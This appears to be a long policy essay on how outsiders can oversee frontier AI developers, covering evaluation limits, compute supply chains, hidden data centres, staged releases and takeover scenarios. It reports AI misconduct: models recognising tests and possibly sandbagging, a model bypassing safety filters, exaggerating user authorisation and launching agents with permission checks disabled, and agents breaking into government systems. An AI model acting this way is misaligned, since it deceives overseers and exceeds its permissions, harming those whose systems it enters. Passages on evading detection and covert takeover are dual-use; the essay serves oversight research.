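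To hide an ability only when it matters, a model or its owner has to know when a test is under way. In November, METR described a study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can tell them apart might behave well on the alignment tests while showing its full ability on the others. The study does not show that models do this, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

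Anthropic tried suppressing the patterns inside Mythos 5 that represent the idea of being evaluated, to see whether its behaviour changed. It also used a helpful-only version to look for sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities. Both methods require access that most outsiders, including ordinary customers, do not have.

An honest model can also score too low if the tester allows too little computing power per attempt. James Tillman of Forethought analyses this problem in his November essay, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. He uses "compute extrapolation" to mean a model's continued improvement when it gets more compute per task than it had in training. To measure it, he first finds a level of compute per task that covers 99% of the compute used in training. The ceiling is how far above that level the model keeps improving, and the slope is how quickly it improves there compared with its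 gains below that level.

Game-playing AI has for years been able to make use of more thinking time than it had in training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had about 0.4 seconds per move while it was learning but about a minute in a tournament, and it used the extra time well. Language models seem to have learned to do something similar more recently. Tillman describes an experiment on competition mathematics by Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), who trained a model in two ways with at most about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. With the standard method, the model's score stopped rising at about 30%, even when it was given more tokens. With the other method, the model reasoned in chunks, keeping only the end of its earlier reasoning each time, and its score was still rising when it reached about 35% at 128,000 tokens.

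The evidence on commercial models is less direct because companies do not publish how much compute they used per training task. Tillman thinks OpenAI and Anthropic began to achieve significant compute extrapolation around the end of 2025. He cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared AI systems with people given ten times as long to think. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to improve as much as the people did, and its successor, Opus 4.6, needed about 46 times as many. The margins of error are large, and there is some evidence against Tillman's dating. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not complete longer tasks when it used compaction, which summarises earlier work so that a model can continue for longer.

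If Tillman is right, the usual kind of safety test can only show that a model lacks a dangerous ability below a certain budget. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises by 10 percentage points each time spending goes up tenfold. If an outside tester who spends $100 per task correctly measures 30%, a company that spends $100,000 per task on the same model will correctly measure 60%.

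The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen signs of the same problem. It found that newer models gain disproportionately from extra compute, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate them by more each year. METR (2026) argues that where the gains do not level off, a score at one level of spending is not a satisfactory measure, and suggests also reporting how much further spending would help. Testers could measure how performance changes with spending on cheap tasks and extrapolate to expensive ones. This could work quite well if the trend stayed smooth. But Tillman says that most tests for dangerous abilities do not yet rely on that kind of reasoning, and extrapolation might miss an ability that appears only at very high spending.

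The problem is probably worst for abilities where a model can easily tell whether it is making progress, such as Tillman's examples of mathematics and hacking. Long effort may help less with persuading a general, since the model gets little feedback until it tries. Outside testers would therefore have particular trouble ruling out takeover routes that rely on hacking, because a company could spend far more on one target than any tester could afford to spend on a trial.

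### What is it being used for?

Companies publish some information about internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have estimated how much of their research AI now does. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring had caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what a user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model had also launched other agents with the permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

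Disclosures like these are valuable because a company with no interest in openness would be unlikely to volunteer them. However, outsiders cannot check the percentage or find out which uses the monitoring did not cover. A rate below 0.01% is also weak evidence against deliberate misuse by a chief executive, who might need only a few private sessions and could ask for them not to be logged, as OpenBrain's chief executive does.

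Some information about use is too commercially sensitive to publish, even when it would be reassuring. Mythos Preview improved faster than the previous trend, so Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances to determine whether AI had caused the speed-up. It concluded that human research was responsible. Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence, but it could not publish the details without revealing the research. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic's account for the most important evidence on whether a feedback loop had begun.

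Companies may also disclose how they use AI internally only after the fact. Axios reported that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said other models had for the first time played a significant role in supervising the new model's training. This isn't sinister in itself, and it may have made the training safer. But the secret-loyalty scenarios also begin with one AI shaping the next, and outsiders learned about this case only afterward.

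Several incidents from 2026 show how long outsiders can remain unaware of what a company's AI has done. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that did not include this one. Australia's prime minister made the break-in public later that month.

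About three months passed between the break-in and the notification, even though the victim was a national government. OpenBrain's chief executive needs less time than that to secure his position. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody planned the Medicare break-in, its direct effects were minor, and a government under serious attack would look harder. But OpenAI itself did not discover what its agent had done until August, so for much of that time even an honest and prompt company would have had nothing to report.

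The company's own checks missed some incidents. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, and Görgen notes that OpenAI had not noticed them. In a separate incident on 19 July, agents gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research systems during a test of hacking ability. In November, dprkay drew attention to a brief OpenAI report about it.

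Transluce's discovery is the most encouraging of these cases because it did not depend on OpenAI being honest or even knowing what had happened. An agent that enters someone else's computer can leave traces there, and the owner or an independent researcher may find them. This makes the rogue-agent scenario hard to hide for long. If a company used its AI to break into the armed forces' systems, such traces might also expose the company before it was ready to act.

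Transluce's work would not help much against a plot that stayed within the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests before release do nothing to catch an AI that misbehaves during training or internal use. A model that retrained other models to serve one person, planned a coup or looked for flaws in a copy of military software would not touch anyone else's computers, so Transluce would have nothing to find. The next system card would contain only what the company knew and decided to include.

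## Which suppliers, customers and funders does a developer depend on?

Even a takeover plot confined to one AI company would probably depend on computers the company doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and pay with money from customers and investors. A chief executive who wanted to take over a country would need these suppliers, customers and investors to keep cooperating until he could manage without them.

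### From chips to users

Claude's suppliers are the easiest to trace of any frontier model's because Anthropic described them in a prospectus for a public share sale, published in October 2026. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the company works closely with Amazon's chip designers to influence future generations of chips. Those designers therefore learn something about Anthropic's plans well before it has the chips.

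Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the main suppliers of data centres, and Elon Musk's SpaceX joined them in May. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held the equivalent of about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That was roughly 40% of all the compute Anthropic used. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quoted.

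The New Carlisle campus can now supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. A power company can hardly overlook a customer that large, and could disconnect it. But the largest planned campuses would have their own off-grid power plants, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), so power companies will have less leverage over them.

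People use Claude through Anthropic's own app or programming interface, through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform, or inside another firm's software. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and Sacra calculates that they brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as venture-capital firms and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's suppliers, customers and competitors (Forlini, 2026).

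| Party | What it can see | What it can withhold | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Orders and technical requirements, often years ahead | Chips they have not yet delivered | Months to years |
| Data centre owners | Power use, network traffic and which machines are busy | The machines | Minutes in an emergency, or 90 days under SpaceX's contract |
| Power companies | Electricity demand | Power from the grid | Minutes, unless the site has its own supply |
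| Cloud platforms that sell the model | Sales and usage on their own platform | Access to their customers | Hours to days |
| Investors and lenders | Accounts, usually every quarter | New money | Months |
| Business customers | The quality, speed and price of released models | Revenue | Days, or until a contract ends |
| Software firms that build on the model | How it compares with rival models in their product | Their users | Days, if the product already works with a second model |
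| Governments, as customers | What they learn from testing and using the model | Contracts and official approval | Weeks to months |

Apart from the 90 days, the times are rough estimates. Data centre owners and power companies could stop a developer fastest, but they know little about what its models are doing. A data centre owner can see that 100,000 chips are running at full power without knowing whether they are being used to write code for a bank or to retrain a model to serve one person. Customers know much more about how a model behaves, but they see only the models that the developer chooses to sell them.

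### Tracking data centres

Outsiders can follow the hardware much more easily than the software. Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* describes how it finds and measures them. A news report or company announcement usually gives a rough location. Analysts then search satellite images for a large building with rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which distinguish it from a warehouse.

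The capacity of a site's cooling equipment is also a guide to the power of its computers, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit document works out to about 212 megawatts.

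Permits are the other main source. Backup generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number of generators and buildings and the owner's name. Analysts work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, then estimate how many there are by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs.

In September, the largest site in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre near Memphis, at about 946 megawatts. New Carlisle had overtaken it by November, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so Colossus 2 could easily be anywhere from 680 to 1,320 megawatts and may still be larger than New Carlisle. TechSpot reported that Colossus 2's builders put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi,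 possibly to get faster approval. Epoch AI's researchers also found those turbines.

Epoch AI once made a larger mistake when it took the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find.

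Images of a building do not show who is using it. SpaceX owns the original Colossus, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Financial filings often provide this information. SpaceX's prospectus revealed its contract with Anthropic in May, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, had already pieced together much of Anthropic's position from filings by its suppliers and investors. To keep a large compute deal secret, a developer would also need its suppliers to leave the deal out of their accounts, which could be illegal if they were publicly listed.

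### Could a company hide a data centre?

Most research on hidden data centres is about states that might cheat on a future AI treaty. Large data centres would be hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even public satellite images show the power lines to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power. It suggests that inspectors might have to visit the smelters to check that none secretly houses chips.

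A state could try to avoid the power lines by generating electricity on site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concluded that hiding the same number of chips under the sea would be technically feasible but demanding, and that the best places to look for signs of it would be the ships laying the power cable and the few factories able to make the pressure vessels. Hiding the chips in a mine would be easier, and hiding them in what looked like an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff traffic there would attract no attention.

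Small data centres are the hardest to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that, somewhere between 0.1 and 10 megawatts, a data centre's power use looks no different from that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. Checking power use would also require utilities to hand over their records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with suppliers' records and inspections, but acknowledges that a well-hidden site with careful operators would still be hard to find.

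For a company, though, a hidden site would be a lot of trouble for little gain. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 100,000 more would have added less than 6%. Hiding its whole fleet, which drew about 1.9 gigawatts, would have taken about 190 buildings of 10 megawatts each. A company would also have to deceive utilities and tax inspectors, whom a government can order to keep quiet about a secret project. A company that already has a million chips in publicly known buildings can use those instead.

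### A surge without new buildings

If AI began to improve its own software very quickly, satellites would detect nothing unusual, because the extra automated researchers would run on the same chips, in the same buildings, using the same amount of electricity. Tracking hardware would be a much better check if experiments needed ever more compute, because the developer would then have to keep adding hardware to keep accelerating.

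A company can also get more compute for research by taking it from its customers. Suppose it uses 40% of its chips for research and 60% to serve customers. Moving all of them to research would increase research compute 2.5-fold. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in each of the last two calendar years, and at that pace a 2.5-fold increase takes about eight months of construction and deliveries, whereas the company in the example needs only the time it takes to reassign its machines.

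Rao's interview suggests that Anthropic could quickly move chips from one use to another. It uses the same three families of chips to develop models, to run Claude for its own staff and to serve customers, and its managers meet often to divide them up. Rao said that they can change the split "on a relatively short time horizon". They also reserve a minimum for model development, even if that makes customers harder to serve.

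Chips that serve customers are well suited to the work that matters in an intelligence explosion, because running an automated researcher is much the same task as answering a customer. Rao pointed out that reinforcement learning also consists largely of running the model many times and scoring the results. A large pretraining run is more demanding because the chips have to work closely together, so chips scattered among many sites might be less useful for it.

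The 40% is only an illustration. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $4 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two. Epoch AI reads press reports as showing that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025.

| Company | Share of compute for research | Rise in research compute if half the customers' share moves | Rise if all of it moves |
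|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 40% | 1.75 times | 2.50 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | 1.50 times | 2.00 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | 1.33 times | 1.66 times |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 69% | 1.23 times | 1.45 times |

In practice, the gain would be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic may not control the machines used when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude through its own platform, and so may be unable to switch them to research. Those machines provided roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and excluding them would reduce the maximum rise from 1.66 times to about 1.5. But both companies' sales have grown greatly since then, and if more of their compute now goes to customers, they have more to divert. It is not clear from Anthropic's recent accounts whether this has happened, because they do not separate the compute it uses for customers from the rest.

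A developer could probably multiply its research compute by 1.5 to 2.5, but only once. That gain is small next to the thousandfold differences that a software intelligence explosion might produce. It could still matter a good deal at the start of one, when a company is a month or two ahead and wants to reach the next model before its rivals.

If Claude stopped working everywhere, the world would know within minutes. A company would be less likely to be noticed if it diverted a fifth or a quarter of its customers' compute, tightened their usage limits and blamed high demand. People would probably believe that explanation. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes limiting usage and delaying new customers as normal responses when new data centres are late. The data centre's owner might be better placed to notice, because traffic to customers would fall while the machines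 used as much power as ever. But nobody has asked cloud companies to look for this pattern, and a new training run would also produce it.

Investors would learn of lost revenue even later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company published this figure on 2 November, so if it had begun to divert compute in early July, investors would have waited four months for figures that showed the lost revenue.

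### Is dependence a veto?

Amazon probably could have crippled Anthropic at the end of 2025, when it supplied about half of Anthropic's compute, counting a second campus in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used. Anthropic has since spread its work more widely, and has spent years on software that moves jobs between kinds of chip, partly so that no one supplier is indispensable. It has also begun to lease data centres, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years, through partners who find the land and power and run the sites. These partners would still physically control the sites, but as property managers they would have less reason to watch what Anthropic was doing than Amazon or Google, which compete with it.

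The big suppliers have reasons both to watch Anthropic and to keep serving it. They compete with Anthropic and would be glad to know what it was doing, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its operations from its use of their machines. But Google expects about $121.3 billion from Anthropic's cloud commitments and also owns part of the company. If Google cut Anthropic off on a mistaken suspicion, it would lose one of its largest customers, damage its investment and face an enormous lawsuit. A supplier is therefore much more likely to act on an order from a government or a court than on its own judgment.

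Even a supplier willing to act might act too late. The 90 days' notice in SpaceX's contract is longer than OpenBrain's chief executive needs to take over. SpaceX could presumably switch the machines off first and argue about the contract afterwards if it had clear evidence of a crime, but in a covert takeover it would have none.

Cutting off the developer might also fail to stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. That leaves many chips that rogue agents could run on, if they could steal or rent them.

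Some developers depend on far fewer outsiders. Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres, sells cloud computing to others and can pay for it all from advertising. Google DeepMind could use about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as OpenAI. Meta and SpaceX also own large numbers of chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute. A plot by DeepMind's staff would still have to get past executives at its parent company, who control the data centres. If those executives led the plot, the outside parties left to stop it would be mainly TSMC, the power companies and the state. TSMC could refuse to make more chips, but that would not affect the millions already running.

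### Customers and investors

No single customer could force a developer to comply with its demands. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year, so it could survive losing even a very large one. It could not survive for long after losing most of them, but it might last long enough to complete a rapid takeover. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it published its prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its third-quarter costs were about $15.5 billion, excluding $2.0 billion in non-cash charges. At that rate, it could operate for about two years with no revenue.

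In practice, the money would run out sooner than that. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and the bills will grow every year. Lenders and suppliers might also demand tougher terms from a company with no sales. But a takeover completed in months would need only a few months of cash. A company would be more constrained if it needed each new funding round to keep operating, as OpenAI arguably did in 2025, when it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). OpenAI's revenue has since grown to an annual rate of over $40 billion.

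Anthropic's shareholders will have little direct power. Its seven founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a trust with no financial interest in the company will generally choose most of the board. Suppliers that invested hold mostly non-voting shares. An investor who disliked what the company was doing could refuse to put in more money or sell its shares, which might lower the share price and alarm staff who own shares. But neither step would stop a model that was already running.

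Investors may be more useful for the information they extract. A company that misleads them can face lawsuits and prosecution, so its lawyers have a strong reason to disclose anything that might matter. On 2 November, nearly three weeks before OpenAI published its chart of pretraining loss, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The risk factors in share offerings are therefore a reasonable place to look for early signs of an intelligence explosion. But these warnings depend on what the lawyers know, and a chief executive who could deceive his own engineers could also deceive his lawyers.

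Investors probably won't object to the acceleration itself. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that public shareholders will make Anthropic favour cheaper products over more capable ones in the near term, which would slow development a little. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. People who buy shares on that basis want fast progress, and would probably welcome a sudden diversion of compute to research.

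### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Early in 2026, Anthropic and one of its most powerful customers, the US Department of Defense, disputed how far a developer can control the use of its model. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department ended its contracts with the company, and officials declared it a risk to the national supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged this in court, and the case was still going on in June, as Particle News reported.

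Losing the contracts was a minor financial threat to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the beginning of June. The label was more dangerous because it could force even military contractors that had no dispute with Anthropic to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic could refuse to supply its own model, but it could not stop the government from using AI in the ways Anthropic objected to, and OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the government instead. A developer's terms of use protect the public from a government only if the other leading developers insist on similar terms, or if the developer is so far ahead that the government cannot do without it. A lead that large could help prevent a coup by the government, but it would be very dangerous if the developer were planning one itself.

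The dispute is some evidence against the OpenBrain scenario, in which the state hands more and more of its work to one company's AI. American officials were furious that a supplier had any say in how they used its product, and were prepared to give up a leading model over this. They might be just as unwilling to depend on an ambitious chief executive. However, they were reacting to restrictions that Anthropic had written down and defended in public. They would have had no apparent reason to object to an AI that did everything they asked while secretly serving someone else.

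President Trump's deadline for phasing out Claude gives a rough idea of how long it takes to change suppliers. He allowed the department six months, although it had been using the model for only a couple of years and other companies were eager to provide a replacement.

### What wide use does to the balance

Selling a model to everyone spreads power. If banks, newspapers, opposition parties and small countries can use AI nearly as good as the developer's own, they can find flaws in their software, check official claims and get good strategic advice. Millions of users are also likely to discover strange behaviour that a few dozen testers missed. A developer that depends on sales has a reason to keep supplying all these users.

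The same sales make customers dependent on the developer. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Some of that growth is new enthusiasm for coding agents, but firms that spend nine times as much on a product have usually rebuilt much of their work around it. Others may rely on Claude without having chosen it, because it is built into software they bought and only the software's supplier could switch to another model.

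Customers' dependence on a developer is an ordinary business problem if several companies sell models of similar quality. A customer whose supplier raises prices or behaves suspiciously can move to another one, at some cost. If one company dominates, its model writes code, screens job applicants and advises officials nearly everywhere, and any hidden loyalty in the model spreads with it. Even without a hidden loyalty, the company would have a great deal of power, because it could threaten to withdraw a model that hospitals and payment systems could no longer do without.

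Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also find it hard to switch Claude off. They own the machines that run it, but they also use it, and the more of their own work they give it, the harder it becomes to stop. A second supplier would help only if its model already worked in their systems and could run on chips that Anthropic did not control, because six months spent looking for a replacement could be too long during a takeover.

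## What do staged releases prevent, and what do they leave open?

Customers can check only the models that a developer gives them, so it matters who gets a new model first and how long everyone else waits. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group, then to larger ones, and fixes problems along the way. Early users find faults that the developer's testers missed. If the model could help criminals, early users can also build defences before criminals get it. More people learn what the model can do at each step, so the developer's lead gets harder to hide.

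Staged release became well known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had trained and released a model of about the same size. Holding GPT-2 back could work only until somebody else built something similar, and the same is true of much more dangerous models today.

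### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser was affected. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

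Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The partners were to search their own code and open-source code for security flaws, and fix them before other people had equally good models. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

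Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and only 97 had confirmed fixes. Many of the reports were presumably just a few weeks old, and the count excludes flaws the partners fixed in their own products. Still, Anthropic knew of about 1,500 flaws in other people's software that had no confirmed fix.

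Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to exploit the flaws its model found. But until those flaws are repaired, a developer that runs a project like Glasswing has an unusually good list of ways to break into other people's computers, which would be very useful to a chief executive planning a takeover. Each repair shortens the list, so Glasswing makes a takeover by hacking harder only as fast as maintainers can repair their software, however many flaws the model finds.

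The partners also had limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### How large was the jump?

Some security experts doubted that the model was special, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Anthropic had little reason to restrict the model if older ones could do largely the same things.

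Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people considered just as good, was about three months ahead. Some of those people had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the partners had a much stronger version.

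The stronger version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a whole network, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. UK AISI, which ran the test, concluded that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security. It planned harder tests in which defenders watch the network and respond.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though it is easier to recognise a flaw in a given piece of code than to find it in an entire operating system. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false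 alarms, but curl is heavily audited and other AI tools had already scanned it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

This is a decent argument for restricting the model. Many defenders can use weaker models to search for flaws in parallel, but an attacker needs a working exploit, and the model improved most at writing those. It is less clear that Glasswing helps defenders, because the partners might have found many of the same flaws with older models if someone had offered them $100 million to look.

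### One model, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with the filters that route risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In collaboration with the US government, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

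A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that such a release would need. Those safeguards had to stop attackers without blocking defenders. Fable 5's safeguards largely did not distinguish between the two. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but that Opus 4.8, a weaker model, would answer most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A hospital's security team that asked Fable 5 to check its network would therefore usually get help from the same weaker model as a criminal.

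In October, Anthropic made it easier for security professionals to get access with fewer filters. They can now apply for one of three levels, each of which includes Mythos 5.1. The original Glasswing partners moved to a level called Specialized Access.

Dividing the model in this way gave the public most of its abilities nine weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Millions of people could see roughly how good it was and use it for their own purposes. But the 5% figure understates the restriction, because people rarely ask a chatbot for help with hacking, weapons or frontier AI development, which are among the abilities that would matter most in a takeover. For these tasks, the company's staff can use the stronger model while nearly everyone else has the weaker one.

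Public access also depends on how quickly safeguards improve. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for them, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Governments can also delay public access, as when OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

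### The danger before release

In January 2025, METR argued that a powerful AI model can do great harm while it is still inside the company. A thief could steal its parameters, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own while working for the company. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people who use them. METR instead compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which are subject to strict security long before anyone uses them.

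A company's own staff are the first users in any staged release, often with the fewest restrictions. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the outside world heard of it. An insider who wanted to use AI to take over a country would already have access by then. A rule delaying public release would not hinder that person, and it might help them by keeping comparable AI from everyone else.

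METR still considers testing before release necessary, because it can stop outsiders from using a model for crime. But METR also wants companies to test models before their staff use them widely, publish their rules for internal use, give whistleblowers much stronger protection, and secure the parameters of their existing models before training more powerful ones. METR points out that even if a company stops using a model or withdraws it from sale, the parameters can still be stolen as long as they exist.

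### Safety and concentrated access

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. They were sensible partners because they maintain much of the world's software, but four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Restricting a model to keep it from criminals also keeps it from newspapers, opposition parties and most governments, and it lets one company decide who deserves access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the best available tools for cyber defence. In June, about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of that number, had Mythos Preview or were about to get it.

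How much a restriction concentrates power depends on the ability being restricted. Giving everyone a model that can help design a pathogen would do little to protect anyone, so society loses little when that ability is restricted. Restrictions on hacking are harder to judge because defenders also benefit from the ability, and they benefit more as they get better at fixing flaws. Ordinary users can do little damage with good strategic or legal advice, but a would-be dictator would benefit greatly from being the only person who had it. Filters on particular subjects, like Fable 5's, therefore concentrate power less than withholding a whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

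Cotra proposes a stricter rule under which a company that uses a model internally must also sell it to anyone who wants it, with a third party checking that the company complies. The company would no longer have exclusive access, and outsiders could test the same AI that its staff were using.

Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to either put Mythos Preview on sale on 24 February, before anyone had fixed the flaws, or keep it from its own staff until it had adequate safeguards, which took until June. A careful company would probably have waited and lost 15 weeks of internal use. The rule would slow such a company's research and give it a strong reason to develop safeguards sooner, but a reckless company would sell the model at once.

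The rule would also need to define what counts as the same model. If selling Fable 5 satisfied the rule, Anthropic's staff could still keep the unfiltered version to themselves, and the rule would have the least effect on the most dangerous abilities. If the rule required selling the unfiltered version too, Anthropic would have to sell help with hacking to everyone. The rule also wouldn't give customers the company's computing power or expose a model's secret loyalty. Cotra therefore also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

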